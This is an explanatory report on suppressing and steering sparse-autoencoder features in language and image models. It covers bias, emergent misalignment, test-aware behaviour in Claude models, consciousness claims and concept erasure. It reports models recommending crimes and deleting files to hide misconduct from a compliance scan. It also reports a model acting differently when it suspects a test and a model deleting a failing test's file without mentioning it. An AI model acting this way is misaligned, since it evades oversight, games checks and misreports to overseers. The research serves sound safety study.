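Steering often changed the answers, but it also affected subjects other than the intended one. Increasing the strength of the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-abortion choices by 50 points, but it also raised the share of anti-immigration choices by 21.6 points. A feature for immigrants taking jobs from native workers raised that share by only 3.9 points.

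The first result also shows that a feature's label can mislead. Someone who wanted to reduce gender bias might well turn up a feature called "gender bias awareness", which would increase the bias instead. A feature that is active on discussions of sexism could make the model's answers more or less biased.

The most promising results came from turning features up. Raising the "multiple perspectives and balance" feature from 0 to 5 lowered the overall bias score by about 3%, the age score by 17% and the disability score by 7%, without reducing accuracy on BBQ. Raising "neutrality and impartiality" also tended to lower all nine scores, but it slightly reduced accuracy. The researchers did not try directional ablation or rescaling features only where they were already active, so a gentler kind of suppression might still work.

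Some of the spillover probably comes from the model rather than the SAE. Claude chose anti-immigration answers 16.3% of the time when Durmus and colleagues told it in a prompt that it generally supported abortion rights, and 51.5% of the time when they told it that it generally opposed abortion. These opinions tend to go together in the text that models learn from, so any method that changes one may change the other.

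Lower bias on one test may not carry over to another, either. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues steered models without an SAE, using directions computed from labelled BBQ questions. Directions tuned on BBQ produced an average improvement of 12.8% on BBQ, 8.3% on the CLEAR-Bias test and only 1% on the StereoSet test.

### When gender is sometimes relevant

Unlike the nurse classifier, a general model needs information about gender, if only to choose the right pronoun, so removing all of it would be a mistake. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether zeroing features could weaken stereotypes about jobs while leaving the model able to recognise which names are usually male or female.

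The researchers gave the chat version of Gemma 2 9B lists of eight names or eight professions and asked it to label each with a gender or a race. They chose up to 100 features per layer, either by each feature's estimated effect on the answer (attribution) or by how closely its activity tracked a particular group (correlation). They then set these features to zero at the end of each name or profession.

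Zeroing the attribution features reduced gender and race stereotypes about professions and preserved accuracy on names. In one case, features that the model used to assign genders to names also affected how it treated professions. Removing them cut the gender bias for professions by 6% and raised accuracy on names by 0.75%.

That 6% reduction reflects only a small change in the model's answers. It is a reduction in the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for gender compares the model's answers with an even split. If a model labels 80% of professions male, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or 0.193. A 6% cut brings it to 0.181, which corresponds to labelling about 79% male.

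The same method failed for education bias. Shan and Mueller asked the model what level of education each profession requires and compared its answers with US labour statistics. Zeroing the attribution features increased the bias, and zeroing the correlation features worked better. Each kind of bias therefore had to be tested separately to find out which set to use.

Results are uneven in other models too. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) reports that switching off individual neurons barely reduced stereotypes in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, and predicts that SAE features would do better. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) only partly supports that prediction. The researchers ablated stereotype-related features one at a time in several languages. Ablating features from Llama Scope clearly reduced bias, but ablating those from two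 sets of SAEs for multilingual models had almost no effect on average. Between 6% and 18% of the features had a consistent effect across languages, and none did across social categories.

Results look better for models that match images with text, where the task is again narrow. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports the best results so far on two collections of face photographs for removing bias from such models without retraining. Its method uses the SAE's encoder rows, while most methods use the decoder directions.

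Even when suppression works, the result may not be neutral. *Micro-experiment*, a forum post about Gemma 2 2B, found that steering a group of female-related features at just −0.1 times their strength changed the model's output from "woman" to "man". Steering the male-related features did not produce a female noun, even at −1 times their strength. The author suggests that "male" is this model's default for people, so suppressing "female" leaves "male" in its place. A quick check suggested that the default is also male in German and French, but female in Spanish.

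## What have laboratories learned by suppressing features that shape a model's conduct?

AI companies also want to know what makes a model behave well or badly in general, for instance what would lead it to recommend crimes or delete evidence of its own mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic have both turned down features in their own large models, mostly to test what was causing the behaviour, and relied on other methods to correct it.

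### Bad car advice and a broadly harmful model

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. Afterwards, the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), reported the same effect in models trained on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

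To see what the training had changed, they used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o before its training as a chatbot. They then compared the model before and after the bad training:

1. They ran both versions on 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and calculated how much each feature's average strength had risen.
2. They took the 1,000 features that had risen most and turned each one up in the original GPT-4o.
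3. They kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while leaving at least 90% of the replies coherent.
4. They turned these ten down in the misaligned models.

In steps 2 and 4, they added or subtracted a fixed multiple of the decoder direction at every token, instead of clamping the feature.

The most powerful of the ten features is active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on "jailbreak" prompts that tell a chatbot to play a character with no rules. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. When they turned it up in the original GPT-4o, the model answered like a comic-book villain. When a user offered it one wish, it asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Turning the feature down in the retrained models suppressed their misalignment. The researchers had selected the ten features for their effect on the original model, so the test on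 the retrained models was a partly independent check, although it used the same 44 questions.

"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" suggests that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text, including villains. On this account, training the model on the bad advice a villain would give strengthens the villain character, along with its other habits. The researchers tested part of this explanation by turning up the toxic persona feature in the original model and measuring its prediction error on the training sets. The error fell on all the sets of bad advice and rose on almost all the sets of good advice. Strengthening the feature therefore helps the model fit the bad data, which makes the explanation more convincing than steering results alone would.

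No single feature accounts for all of the misaligned behaviour, though. Turning up the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, whereas turning up a feature for sarcasm and satire did reduce its accuracy. No misaligned model's pattern of bad behaviour matched that of any single feature.

The result also holds outside OpenAI. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four open-weight models. Turning up individual features in an aligned model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned, and steering misaligned models brought their rates of misaligned answers nearly back to normal. The training that caused the misalignment had also weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. When the researchers searched a million web documents for the sources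 of the harmful features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination.

### More training as the remedy

Wang and colleagues also used more training to try to repair a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. About 120 examples of secure code brought the share of misaligned answers down to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. A similar amount of correct health advice brought it down to 0.5%, though it had nothing to do with code. But the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code, and its toxic persona feature stayed somewhat stronger than it had been originally.

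Because the remedy is so easy, there is little reason to run a chatbot with the feature permanently turned down. Wang and colleagues suggest using SAE features as an early warning instead. When they mixed bad examples into good training data, the toxic persona feature became stronger once 5% of the examples were bad, while the model still scored 0% for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared only once the share of bad examples reached somewhere between 25% and 75%. The feature was also stronger in a GPT-4o model trained to cheat on coding tests. That model also scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 questions, but it was more deceptive in other tests.

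They acknowledge that this was a relatively easy case, because they already knew what behaviour they were looking for, it was easy to produce, and the extra training was short enough that the old SAE still worked. A real warning system would have to catch problems that nobody has seen yet. As a partial test, they ranked the features again using only the training examples, without the 44 questions. The toxic persona came 58th, and three sarcasm features were also in the top 100. A person could read 100 labels, but would still have to work out which ones mattered.

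### Does a model behave well because it recognises a test?

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model Anthropic released in 2025, behaved very well in safety tests but often remarked that it was being tested. If it behaved well only because it recognized the tests, the results would be a poor guide to its conduct in real use. Anthropic's safety report, the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, describes how researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested to see whether its conduct got worse.

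The researchers used 14 directions, of which ten were SAE features. Four of those features had become stronger during training, including one labelled "fake or suspicious content". The other six included "living in a simulation or dream". The remaining four directions did not come from an SAE. The researchers computed one of them by subtracting the model's activations on "The following is a real scenario" from its activations on "The following is a fictional scenario". They steered the model away from each direction at every token.

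The main test used 100 invented scenarios, called honeypots, that give the model a job to do and an opportunity to misbehave. Other scenarios involved research sabotage and financial crime. Claude Sonnet 4 is the previous model, without steering.

| Scenarios | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Its misconduct, no steering | Its misconduct, one direction suppressed | Sonnet 4's misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
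| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, mostly 5% or less | About 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention a test less often in the honeypots. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten randomly chosen SAE features by the same amount, which reduced these mentions less and produced no misconduct. The choice of direction clearly mattered here, whereas in some of the unlearning experiments random directions produced much of the effect.

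In one honeypot, Claude has been sharing a company's techniques with students. A compliance scan is about to uncover this, but Claude can delete the files without leaving a record. Claude normally refused to delete them, and its reply did not mention a test. When the researchers suppressed the direction for "testing" as opposed to "conversation", it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Anthropic sees this as a hint that Claude had recognised the test without saying so. But Claude also deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual, so the steering may have made it reason less well.

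The researchers also ran longer tests, in which another AI model invents a situation and keeps developing it. In one, Claude runs mining equipment in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Normally, Claude called the situation a test and refused to take part. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it kept maximising production after learning that the mine was poisoning villagers' water. In another test, Claude trained a model on data marked "do not use" while stating that this broke the rules. It mostly went along with harmful instructions and showed no sign of pursuing aims of its own.

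### What the misconduct rates mean

The 9% is the highest result from 14 directions, at strengths the researchers had adjusted to get a large effect without garbling the text, so it should not be taken as Claude's true rate of misconduct. But each experiment suppressed only one direction, and the model may represent a test in several ways, so it probably kept some awareness of being tested.

It is also unclear what the model lost. A feature for "fake or suspicious content" might help Claude to recognise real scams as well as artificial tests. If so, suppressing it would make Claude easier to fool, whether or not it thought the situation was real. Anthropic thinks it unlikely that some of the directions mix awareness of tests with ethical behaviour, because neither the sentences used to make the directions nor the texts that activate the features are about good or bad conduct. This reasoning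 does less to rule out the possibility that Claude became worse at recognising scams.

Anthropic also checked whether the features matter when nobody is steering the model, which the Golden Gate demonstration did not do. It collected 1,000 replies to the honeypots from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 and looked at those that didn't mention a test. The strengths of the four features that had grown during training only weakly predicted which of these replies contained misconduct, so the features explain at most a small part of the model's normal behaviour.

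Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5 behaves better than earlier models partly, but not only, because it recognises tests. This seems fair, since the model's misconduct stayed below Sonnet 4's even with the directions suppressed, and didn't rise at all in the financial crime scenarios. The earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the same steering and sometimes behaved worse than Sonnet 4, so the later training seems to have brought some real improvement.

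In these experiments, researchers suppressed features to check the tests. They expected the model to behave worse if the tests had made it look better behaved than it was. Suppression can therefore weaken a model's safeguards as well as help researchers examine them.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic has continued to have trouble with models that recognise tests. Willison quotes its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which left out the full results for scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes. The model had often said that these were tests, so Anthropic didn't trust the results to show how it would behave in real situations.

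Suppressing representations of a test in Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, made the model somewhat more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from the company deploying it, but had little effect on other behaviour. Anthropic's system card, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, gives two possible explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than in tests. Or checking whether it is being tested may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would also check in real life and be just as careful. The suppression reduced what the model said about tests much more than it reduced its unspoken awareness of them.

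Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, describes similar experiments on an early version of that model. This time, the researchers made the three suppressed directions from pairs of prompts instead of taking them from an SAE. The directions represented recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. For the random controls, the researchers used pairs such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". Suppressing the three directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with misuse. Deception scores rose slightly, but no conversation scored above 4 out of 10. Even with the steering, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it.

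When researchers suppressed Claude Opus 4.7's representation of being in a test, its deceptive behaviour reportedly rose more than it had in earlier models.

In one coding task from the audit of Mythos Preview, a user told the model to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. The model's solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and didn't mention this in its report. An SAE feature related to knowingly breaking rules was active as it did so. A newer tool, which describes activations in words, also repeatedly indicated that the model was considering how someone would grade its work. The researchers found no SAE feature for this, and suspect that their SAE was too small to have learned one. This seriously limits suppression, because researchers can only turn down features that the SAE has learned.

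Researchers also steered Mythos Preview with directions for emotions, which they took from its activations on stories about characters who felt those emotions. According to hugobowne's *White-Box Interpretability*, steering towards positive emotions made destructive actions more common, and steering towards negative emotions made such actions less common.

Later reports suggest that models are getting better at telling tests from real use. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, though so far this had only modest effects on its behaviour. An outside review, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that Anthropic underestimates how often its models recognise tests. It adds that the AI evaluators mostly come from the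 same family as the model they evaluate, so they may share its assumptions.

By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 used descriptions of internal activations in words instead of suppression. In some cases, these indicated that an early version of the model had recognised a test and behaved well without mentioning it. In others, the model seemed to treat the situation as fake and took an unauthorised action. Recognising a test can therefore make conduct better or worse, and a suppression experiment that reports only an average could miss this.

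### Steering in a released model

The case closest to everyday use came in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic announced that in a narrow set of cases it would alter requests and steer the model without telling users, to keep the model from helping to develop competing frontier models. After a strongly negative reaction, Anthropic changed this within 48 hours, and Fable 5 now visibly hands such requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 confirms that an earlier edition described a different version of these safeguards.

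The steering was meant as a safeguard, not an experiment, and thezvi's account doesn't connect it with SAE features. The objection was also to its secrecy, because a user can see when a model refuses or when another model takes over, but can't easily tell whether a poor answer comes from steering or from the model's own limits.

### Deception features and claims of consciousness

Researchers have also suppressed features to test whether a model's statements about itself are sincere. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) asked models to keep focusing on their own focusing, then asked what, if anything, the direct subjective experience was. Seven commercial models described an experience in 66% to 100% of trials. After control prompts, such as one about Roman history, six of the seven almost never did.

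Such descriptions could be role-play. To test this, the researchers used Llama 3.3 70B and Goodfire's SAE, choosing features with labels such as "acts of deception and dishonesty" and "the assistant is actively roleplaying a character". They gave the model the prompt about focusing, turned two to four of these features up or down together, and asked whether it was conscious. The answer was yes in 96% of 50 trials with the features turned down, and in 16% of 50 trials with them turned up.

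Turning up the role-play features produced fewer claims of consciousness, the opposite of what would be expected if the model were only playing a conscious character. Berg and colleagues suggest that the denials may be the role-play, since companies train chatbots to deny being conscious. They also ran the same steering on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to catch common misconceptions. The model scored 0.44 with the features turned down and 0.20 with them turned up, which they see as evidence that the features affect honesty in general. But because this compares two steered versions of the model, it doesn't show that turning the features down made the model more truthful than it normally is. Turning them up may have made it less truthful.

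One objection is that suppressing the features just weakens the training to deny consciousness. Berg and colleagues reply that the same steering had little effect on how the model responded to requests for violent, sexual or other content that chatbots learn to avoid, and that it produced no claims of experience after the control prompts. The first result suggests that the steering doesn't loosen the model's training in general, but it could still loosen this one habit. The second result is compatible with either view. The prompt about focusing may create an experience that the model then reports honestly, or it may make "yes" a natural way to continue the conversation, with the features affecting only whether the model says it.

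The feature labels are another weak point. One feature is labeled as representing instructions to keep up a role by concealing an artificial nature. A chatbot pretending to be human would presumably claim to be conscious, yet turning this feature up made the model deny being conscious. Suppressing a feature also doesn't guarantee that the model's statements are sincere. When Templeton and colleagues turned down Claude's assistant feature, Claude falsely said it was a person.

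Berg and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model copies the way people write about their inner lives without representing this as role-play. Suppressing the role-play features would then not affect the copying. Anthropic's work on other models gives some reason to take this kind of explanation seriously. When a simulated user asked Mythos Preview about its consciousness, it answered thoughtfully, but the conversation appeared as a manipulation test in descriptions of its activations. An early version of Mythos 5.1 sometimes gave introspective answers that it seemed to represent internally as a scripted performance.

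Berg and colleagues don't claim that any of these models is conscious. They say that researchers will need base models, which haven't been trained to deny consciousness, to tell whether a model is really reporting on itself or has just become less inclined to deny being conscious.

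## Does suppression work better in image generators?

Image generators are a convenient place to test suppression because it is easy to check whether a picture contains a cat. It is much harder to tell whether a chatbot's claim to be conscious is sincere. Removal rates are higher in image generators than for most knowledge in language models, though many of the pictures come out damaged.

### From noise to a picture

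The image generators in these studies are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. To make a picture, the model starts with random noise. At each step, guided by the user's prompt, it estimates which part of the picture is noise and removes some of it. The studies below use between one and 100 steps. Their models come from the Stable Diffusion family, which works on a compressed version of the picture. The network that removes the noise, called a U-net, shrinks this compressed version to a coarse grid and then enlarges it again.

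The U-net has several cross-attention blocks, in which each cell of the grid takes in information from the words of the prompt. Researchers usually attach an SAE to the output of one of these blocks. If the grid there is 16 by 16, each step produces 256 activations, one for each patch of the picture. The SAE processes each patch separately, as an SAE for a language model does with each token.

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) studied what individual features control in SDXL Turbo, a model that needs only one to four steps to generate a picture. They trained SAEs on what four of its 11 cross-attention blocks add to the activations. They also built a tool that lets a user paint over part of a picture and add or subtract one feature's decoder direction there as the model generates the picture. Using this tool, they found that one block mostly affects composition,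 another details and a third style.

They then tested this with pairs of prompts, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same prompt with "bunny", starting from identical noise. They located the animal in each picture, subtracted some of the bunny's features and added some of the pig's, which produced an animal with traits of both. Across nine kinds of edit, the detail block's features worked best for adding, deleting or changing objects, and the style block's for changing colours, backgrounds and styles. They had trained the SAEs using pictures generated in one step, but the features also worked in a related model that takes 20 steps. This is useful because suppression has to work throughout the process.

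### Removing styles and objects

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, used SAE features to remove whole styles and objects from Stable Diffusion. They switched off each cross-attention block in turn and found that losing one block damaged objects most, while losing another almost eliminated the style. They then trained an SAE with 20,480 features on each of these two blocks, using activations from every denoising step.

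To choose features for a concept, they score every feature at every step:

score = (feature's share of total strength on pictures with the concept) − (its share on other pictures)

A feature's score for a concept is its share of the total activation on pictures of that concept, minus its share on other pictures. A feature that supplies 4% of the total on pictures of cats and 0.1% on the rest scores 0.039, while a stronger feature that supplies 6% on both scores zero. The researchers discard features that are dead or active almost everywhere, then keep the top scorers. Suppressing a style took one feature per step, and suppressing an object took an average of 1.9.

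While the model runs, they look for patches where a chosen feature is stronger than its average for that step, and replace its strength there:

new strength = γ × (average strength on pictures with the concept) × (current strength)

If γ is −5, the average is 0.5 and the current strength is 2, the new strength is −5. This conditionally pushes the strength below zero, as in the stronger experiments on language models. A γ of −1 worked for every style, but objects needed values from −1 to −30, which the researchers tuned separately for each object.

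They tested the method on *UnlearnCanvas* (2024), a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 kinds of object. The prompts have the form "An image of cats in Cartoon style", and image classifiers judge the results. The researchers remove one style or object at a time and count how often the classifier no longer recognises it. They also count how often it still recognises the others. These are the results for SAeUron and three methods that change the model's weights:

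| Target | Method | Target removed | Others of the same kind kept | Other kind kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | SAeUron | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| Style | ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% |
| Object | SAeUron | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% |
| Object | SalUn | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| Object | UCE | 94.3% | 39.4% | 34.7% |

"Other kind" means objects when the target is a style, and styles when the target is an object. SAeUron had the best average of the ten methods at removing styles. It came second at removing objects, well behind SalUn, mostly because removing an object often spoiled the style of other pictures.

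Cywiński and Deja also removed six styles one after another. SAeUron kept removing them while preserving nearly everything else, whereas the other methods damaged the model more with each style. SAeUron only has to add another feature to its list, and never changes the weights. Anyone who has the weights can therefore run the model without SAeUron, just as they could run a language model without a clamp.

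How well suppression works depends heavily on the SAE's training data. When Cywiński and Deja trained an SAE on only half of the styles, SAeUron removed 99.8% of the styles in the training data but only 51% of the others.

### Hostile prompts

An attacker can search for a few extra words that bring a removed concept back. Cywiński and Deja used an attack that adds five tokens to the start of the prompt and improves them over 40 rounds. It barely affected the removal of styles, but the classifier recognised the removed objects much more often after the attack. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) report that SAeUron's removal rate fell from 83.7% to 34.2% after the attack.

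Cywiński and Deja argue that most of these successes are false. SAeUron often removes the object and puts nothing in its place, so the classifier must label a picture with no object in it, and the attack counts as successful if any label names the target. If the labels were random and independent, 40 labels drawn from 20 objects would include the target 87% of the time. A separate measure of how well the picture matches the object's name rose only from 0.233 before the attack to 0.240 after a successful one.

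This is a good defence of SAeUron, but it also weakens the benchmark. If the classifier's label is only a guess, a picture can count as a successful removal just because the label came out as "dog" instead of "cat".

### Damaged pictures

Suppression can also count as a success when it ruins the picture. Cassano and colleagues had a vision-language model look for artifacts, such as large grey blobs that don't fit the rest of the picture. It found them in 57% of the pictures in which SAeUron had suppressed an object (98% for birds), compared with 2% without suppression.

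People may be stricter than the vision-language model in judging artifacts. In a sample of 150 pictures, a majority of human judges saw artifacts in 91% of those from a related method. The model's figure for that method was only 40%.

The likely cause is the size of the change to the activations. In normal use, most activations at this block have a length of around 100, but after suppression some reached 1,000. With a typical setting for SAeUron, about half of the altered activations had lengths outside the normal range. Strong negative clamps probably damage text for a similar reason.

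Cassano and colleagues therefore use the features only to find the object. They replace the activation at each patch where the object appears with one from a randomly chosen patch elsewhere in the same picture. With SAeUron's features, this cut artifacts from 57% to 16% and raised the share of styles kept from 74% to 87%, while the removal rate fell from 87% to 85%. But dogs and people came out about as damaged as before, and the attack with extra tokens still worked.

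### ESSI: finding features inside the object

SAeUron's search is expensive, because it generates pictures with many combinations of features and strengths. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, proposes a cheaper search, using SDXL Turbo and the SAEs of Surkov and colleagues:

1. Generate 25 pictures of an object and have another model outline it in each.
2. Rank the features with SAeUron's score, but count only patches inside the outlines, so that the background has no influence.
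3. Keep the smallest number of top features that lets a linear classifier tell patches inside the outline from those outside, with at least 95% of the accuracy it gets from all the features.
4. For removal, find the weakest negative multiplier that hides the object from a second classifier, which reads the full activations. At most 5% of the patches it had recognised may remain recognisable.
5. For insertion, add the same features' decoder directions to patches showing a different object. Find the weakest multiplier that makes 95% of those patches look like the target to a classifier.

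The search for strengths generates no new pictures. Baker compared this with trying seven removal strengths on real pictures, and did the same for a new implementation of SAeUron:

| Method | How the strength was chosen | Target removed | Other objects kept | Insertion score | Operations per object (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESSI | Classifier | 67.6% | 99.0% | 1.99 | 28 |
| ESSI | Trying pictures | 82.7% | 99.5% | 2.64 | 30,600 |
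| SAeUron | Classifier | 72.2% | 97.8% | 2.59 | 250,000 |
| SAeUron | Trying pictures | 93.7% | 98.3% | 2.48 | 250,000 |

The version of ESSI that needs the least compute uses about 1/9,000 as much as SAeUron, but the object it is meant to remove still appears in about a third of the images. With the suppression strengths that work better, ESSI uses about an eighth as much compute as SAeUron and still removes objects less effectively.

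ESSI did best at insertion when Baker reversed the sign of the removal strength found by testing on pictures, instead of using the separate insertion strength. The insertion score is the change in the classifier's score for the target object divided by the average change for the other 19 objects. It doesn't distinguish increases from decreases in the target's score, so a high value doesn't prove that the object appeared.

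Results varied between objects much more than the averages show. With suppression strengths chosen by testing them on pictures, ESSI removed every bear, frog and waterfall, but almost no people. SAeUron removed most of the people. ESSI was also less effective on architecture and the sea than on most other objects.

The choice of block and features also seems to matter. Cassano and colleagues used SAEs from the same set but suppressed features at a different block of SDXL Turbo, and they removed only 14% of objects.

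### Why might pictures be easier?

None of these studies included matched tests on text and images, so any explanation of the difference is partly a guess, though there is evidence for some of the ideas behind the explanations.

One possible explanation is that an object occupies a specific part of an image. The features Cywiński and Deja chose for butterflies are active only on the butterfly, so suppressing them can leave the rest of the picture unchanged. A fact about biology isn't confined to one part of a paragraph in the same way. The patch-replacement experiment is the most direct test of this idea, and it suggests that knowing the location mainly reduces the damage. Traces of the object also extend beyond its edges. When Cassano and colleagues replaced only the patches where SAeUron's features detected the object, and not the neighbouring patches, the removal rate fell from 85% to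 49%.

Location can't be the whole explanation, because styles are spread across the picture and SAeUron removes them better than objects.

Another possible reason is that researchers can look at the resulting pictures. Baker's comparison supports this for SAeUron, where choosing the suppression strength by testing it on pictures, instead of using a classifier on the activations, raised removal from 72% to 94% with the same features. ESSI gained 15 points. But of two other ways of choosing features, one gained only 3 points and the other lost 6, so checking pictures isn't always enough. Researchers can also check a language model's answers, though these may not reveal everything it knows.

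A concept may also have fewer indirect forms in a picture. Someone can describe how to grow a virus without naming it, while a picture of a cat has to look like a cat. No experiment here tests this. *SAEmnesia* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, addresses the related problem of feature splitting by using labelled pictures to train the SAE to tie each concept to one feature. In Cassano and colleagues' comparison, this raised the average of the three benchmark scores for objects from 82.3% to 91.5%. Splitting therefore seems to be a problem in image models too, even if a smaller one.

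The benchmark may account for much of the difference. Its ordinary prompts name the target, and SAeUron's full SAEs were trained on all the styles they had to remove. The drop to 51% on unseen styles shows how much that training helps. A fairer comparison with hazardous biology would use rare concepts and prompts that refer to them only indirectly.

A missing object does not prove that the model has lost the concept. ESSI searches for removal strengths that hide the object from a classifier in at least 95% of the patches where it was recognisable, yet the object still appeared in 32% of the finished pictures. Some searches may have hit their limit before reaching that target, but Baker notes that later blocks and the prompt can also restore the object. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026), Shi, Wei and colleagues studied methods that edit the weights. They could often bring back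 removed objects and nudity by adding directions taken from the original model, though those directions may have supplied part of what was missing.

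## Does an SAE steer or suppress better than simpler methods?

Training SAEs for a large model takes a lot of computing power, and someone still has to find the right feature among thousands or millions. If the only goal is to make a chatbot talk about bridges, or stop talking about them, other methods take less computing power and effort.

### The rivals

Of the simpler methods, prompting takes the fewest resources. It adds an instruction, such as "mention the Golden Gate Bridge in every reply", to the model's input. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on examples of the desired behaviour. RMU, the method the unlearning studies usually compare SAEs with, is a kind of fine-tuning. LoRA, a popular version that takes fewer resources, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights that are added to them.

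Two other methods also work on activations but, unlike SAEs, need labelled examples. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers train it to distinguish texts with a concept from texts without it, and can then use its weights as a steering direction. The difference-in-means method needs no training. Researchers average the activations on texts with the concept, subtract the average on texts without it, and add a multiple of the result to the activations while the model runs.

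The two-dimensional example has four kinds of token: neutral (0, 0), "cat" (1, 0), "happy" (0.6, 0.8) and both (1.6, 0.8). The tokens with "cat" average (1.3, 0.4) and those without it average (0.3, 0.4). The difference is (1, 0), exactly the "cat" direction. But with only two examples, a happy cat and a neutral token, the difference is (1.6, 0.8), and steering with it adds as much "happy" as "cat".

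This may be why SAEs did well in Anthropic's own comparison in 2024. Templeton and colleagues tried to steer Claude 3 Sonnet with directions made from a few examples of a concept, and most of these directions failed, while SAE features worked. But this was a weak test of the simpler method, since anyone can have a language model write a hundred examples.

A probe can be excellent at detecting a concept but poor at steering towards it. The best vector for reading "cat" without interference from "happy" was (1, −0.75). Adding that vector to an activation adds 1.56 times the "cat" direction and subtracts 0.94 times the "happy" direction.

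### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared all these methods on the same two tests. It used the chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, at two layers of each, and the public Gemma Scope SAEs. The 500 concepts for each layer came from Neuronpedia's list of feature labels, so each concept supposedly had an SAE feature that represented it.

The competing methods were trained on 144 examples per concept. Half were replies that a language model had written to include the concept, and half were Gemma's ordinary replies.

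In the first test, detection, each method scored new texts for the presence of the concept, including some difficult ones that used a related word in another sense. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

The second test was steering. For each concept, Gemma answered ten everyday instructions while each method pushed it towards the concept. Another language model scored each reply 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. A reply with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and a reply with a zero on any of them gets 0, even if the other two scores are 2. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, used five of the instructions to choose the best one for each concept, and reported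 the score on the other five.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' method, trains one direction per concept for both detection and steering. The labelled SAE features ranked ninth of 12 methods at detection and seventh of 12 at steering. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 at detection, though it probably benefited from words that the model that wrote the examples tended to use.

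Prompting's steering score rose from about 0.71 on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma to 1.07 on the 9-billion one, while the SAE scores hardly changed. More capable models follow instructions better, so the gap between prompting and SAEs may well be wider in the models people use now.

Wu and colleagues think the labels partly explain the poor results, because Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions tend to name particular words and miss broader ideas. Using the training examples to choose a feature raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse, so the features that were best at detecting a concept weren't the best at producing it.

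AxBench measures only how well a method adds a concept. Fewer studies compare methods for suppressing one, and their results are more mixed. In the unlearning studies, RMU and SAE clamps each did better on some of the tests. Wu and colleagues mention an earlier study in which researchers tried to stop models from writing regular expressions (patterns for matching text) in code. Its results favoured SAEs, as no other method beat them on one measure without doing worse on another.

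### Why Google DeepMind gave SAEs lower priority

In March 2025, two months after AxBench, the Google DeepMind interpretability team that had developed the Gated and JumpReLU designs announced that it would put less effort into SAEs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained the decision in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025).

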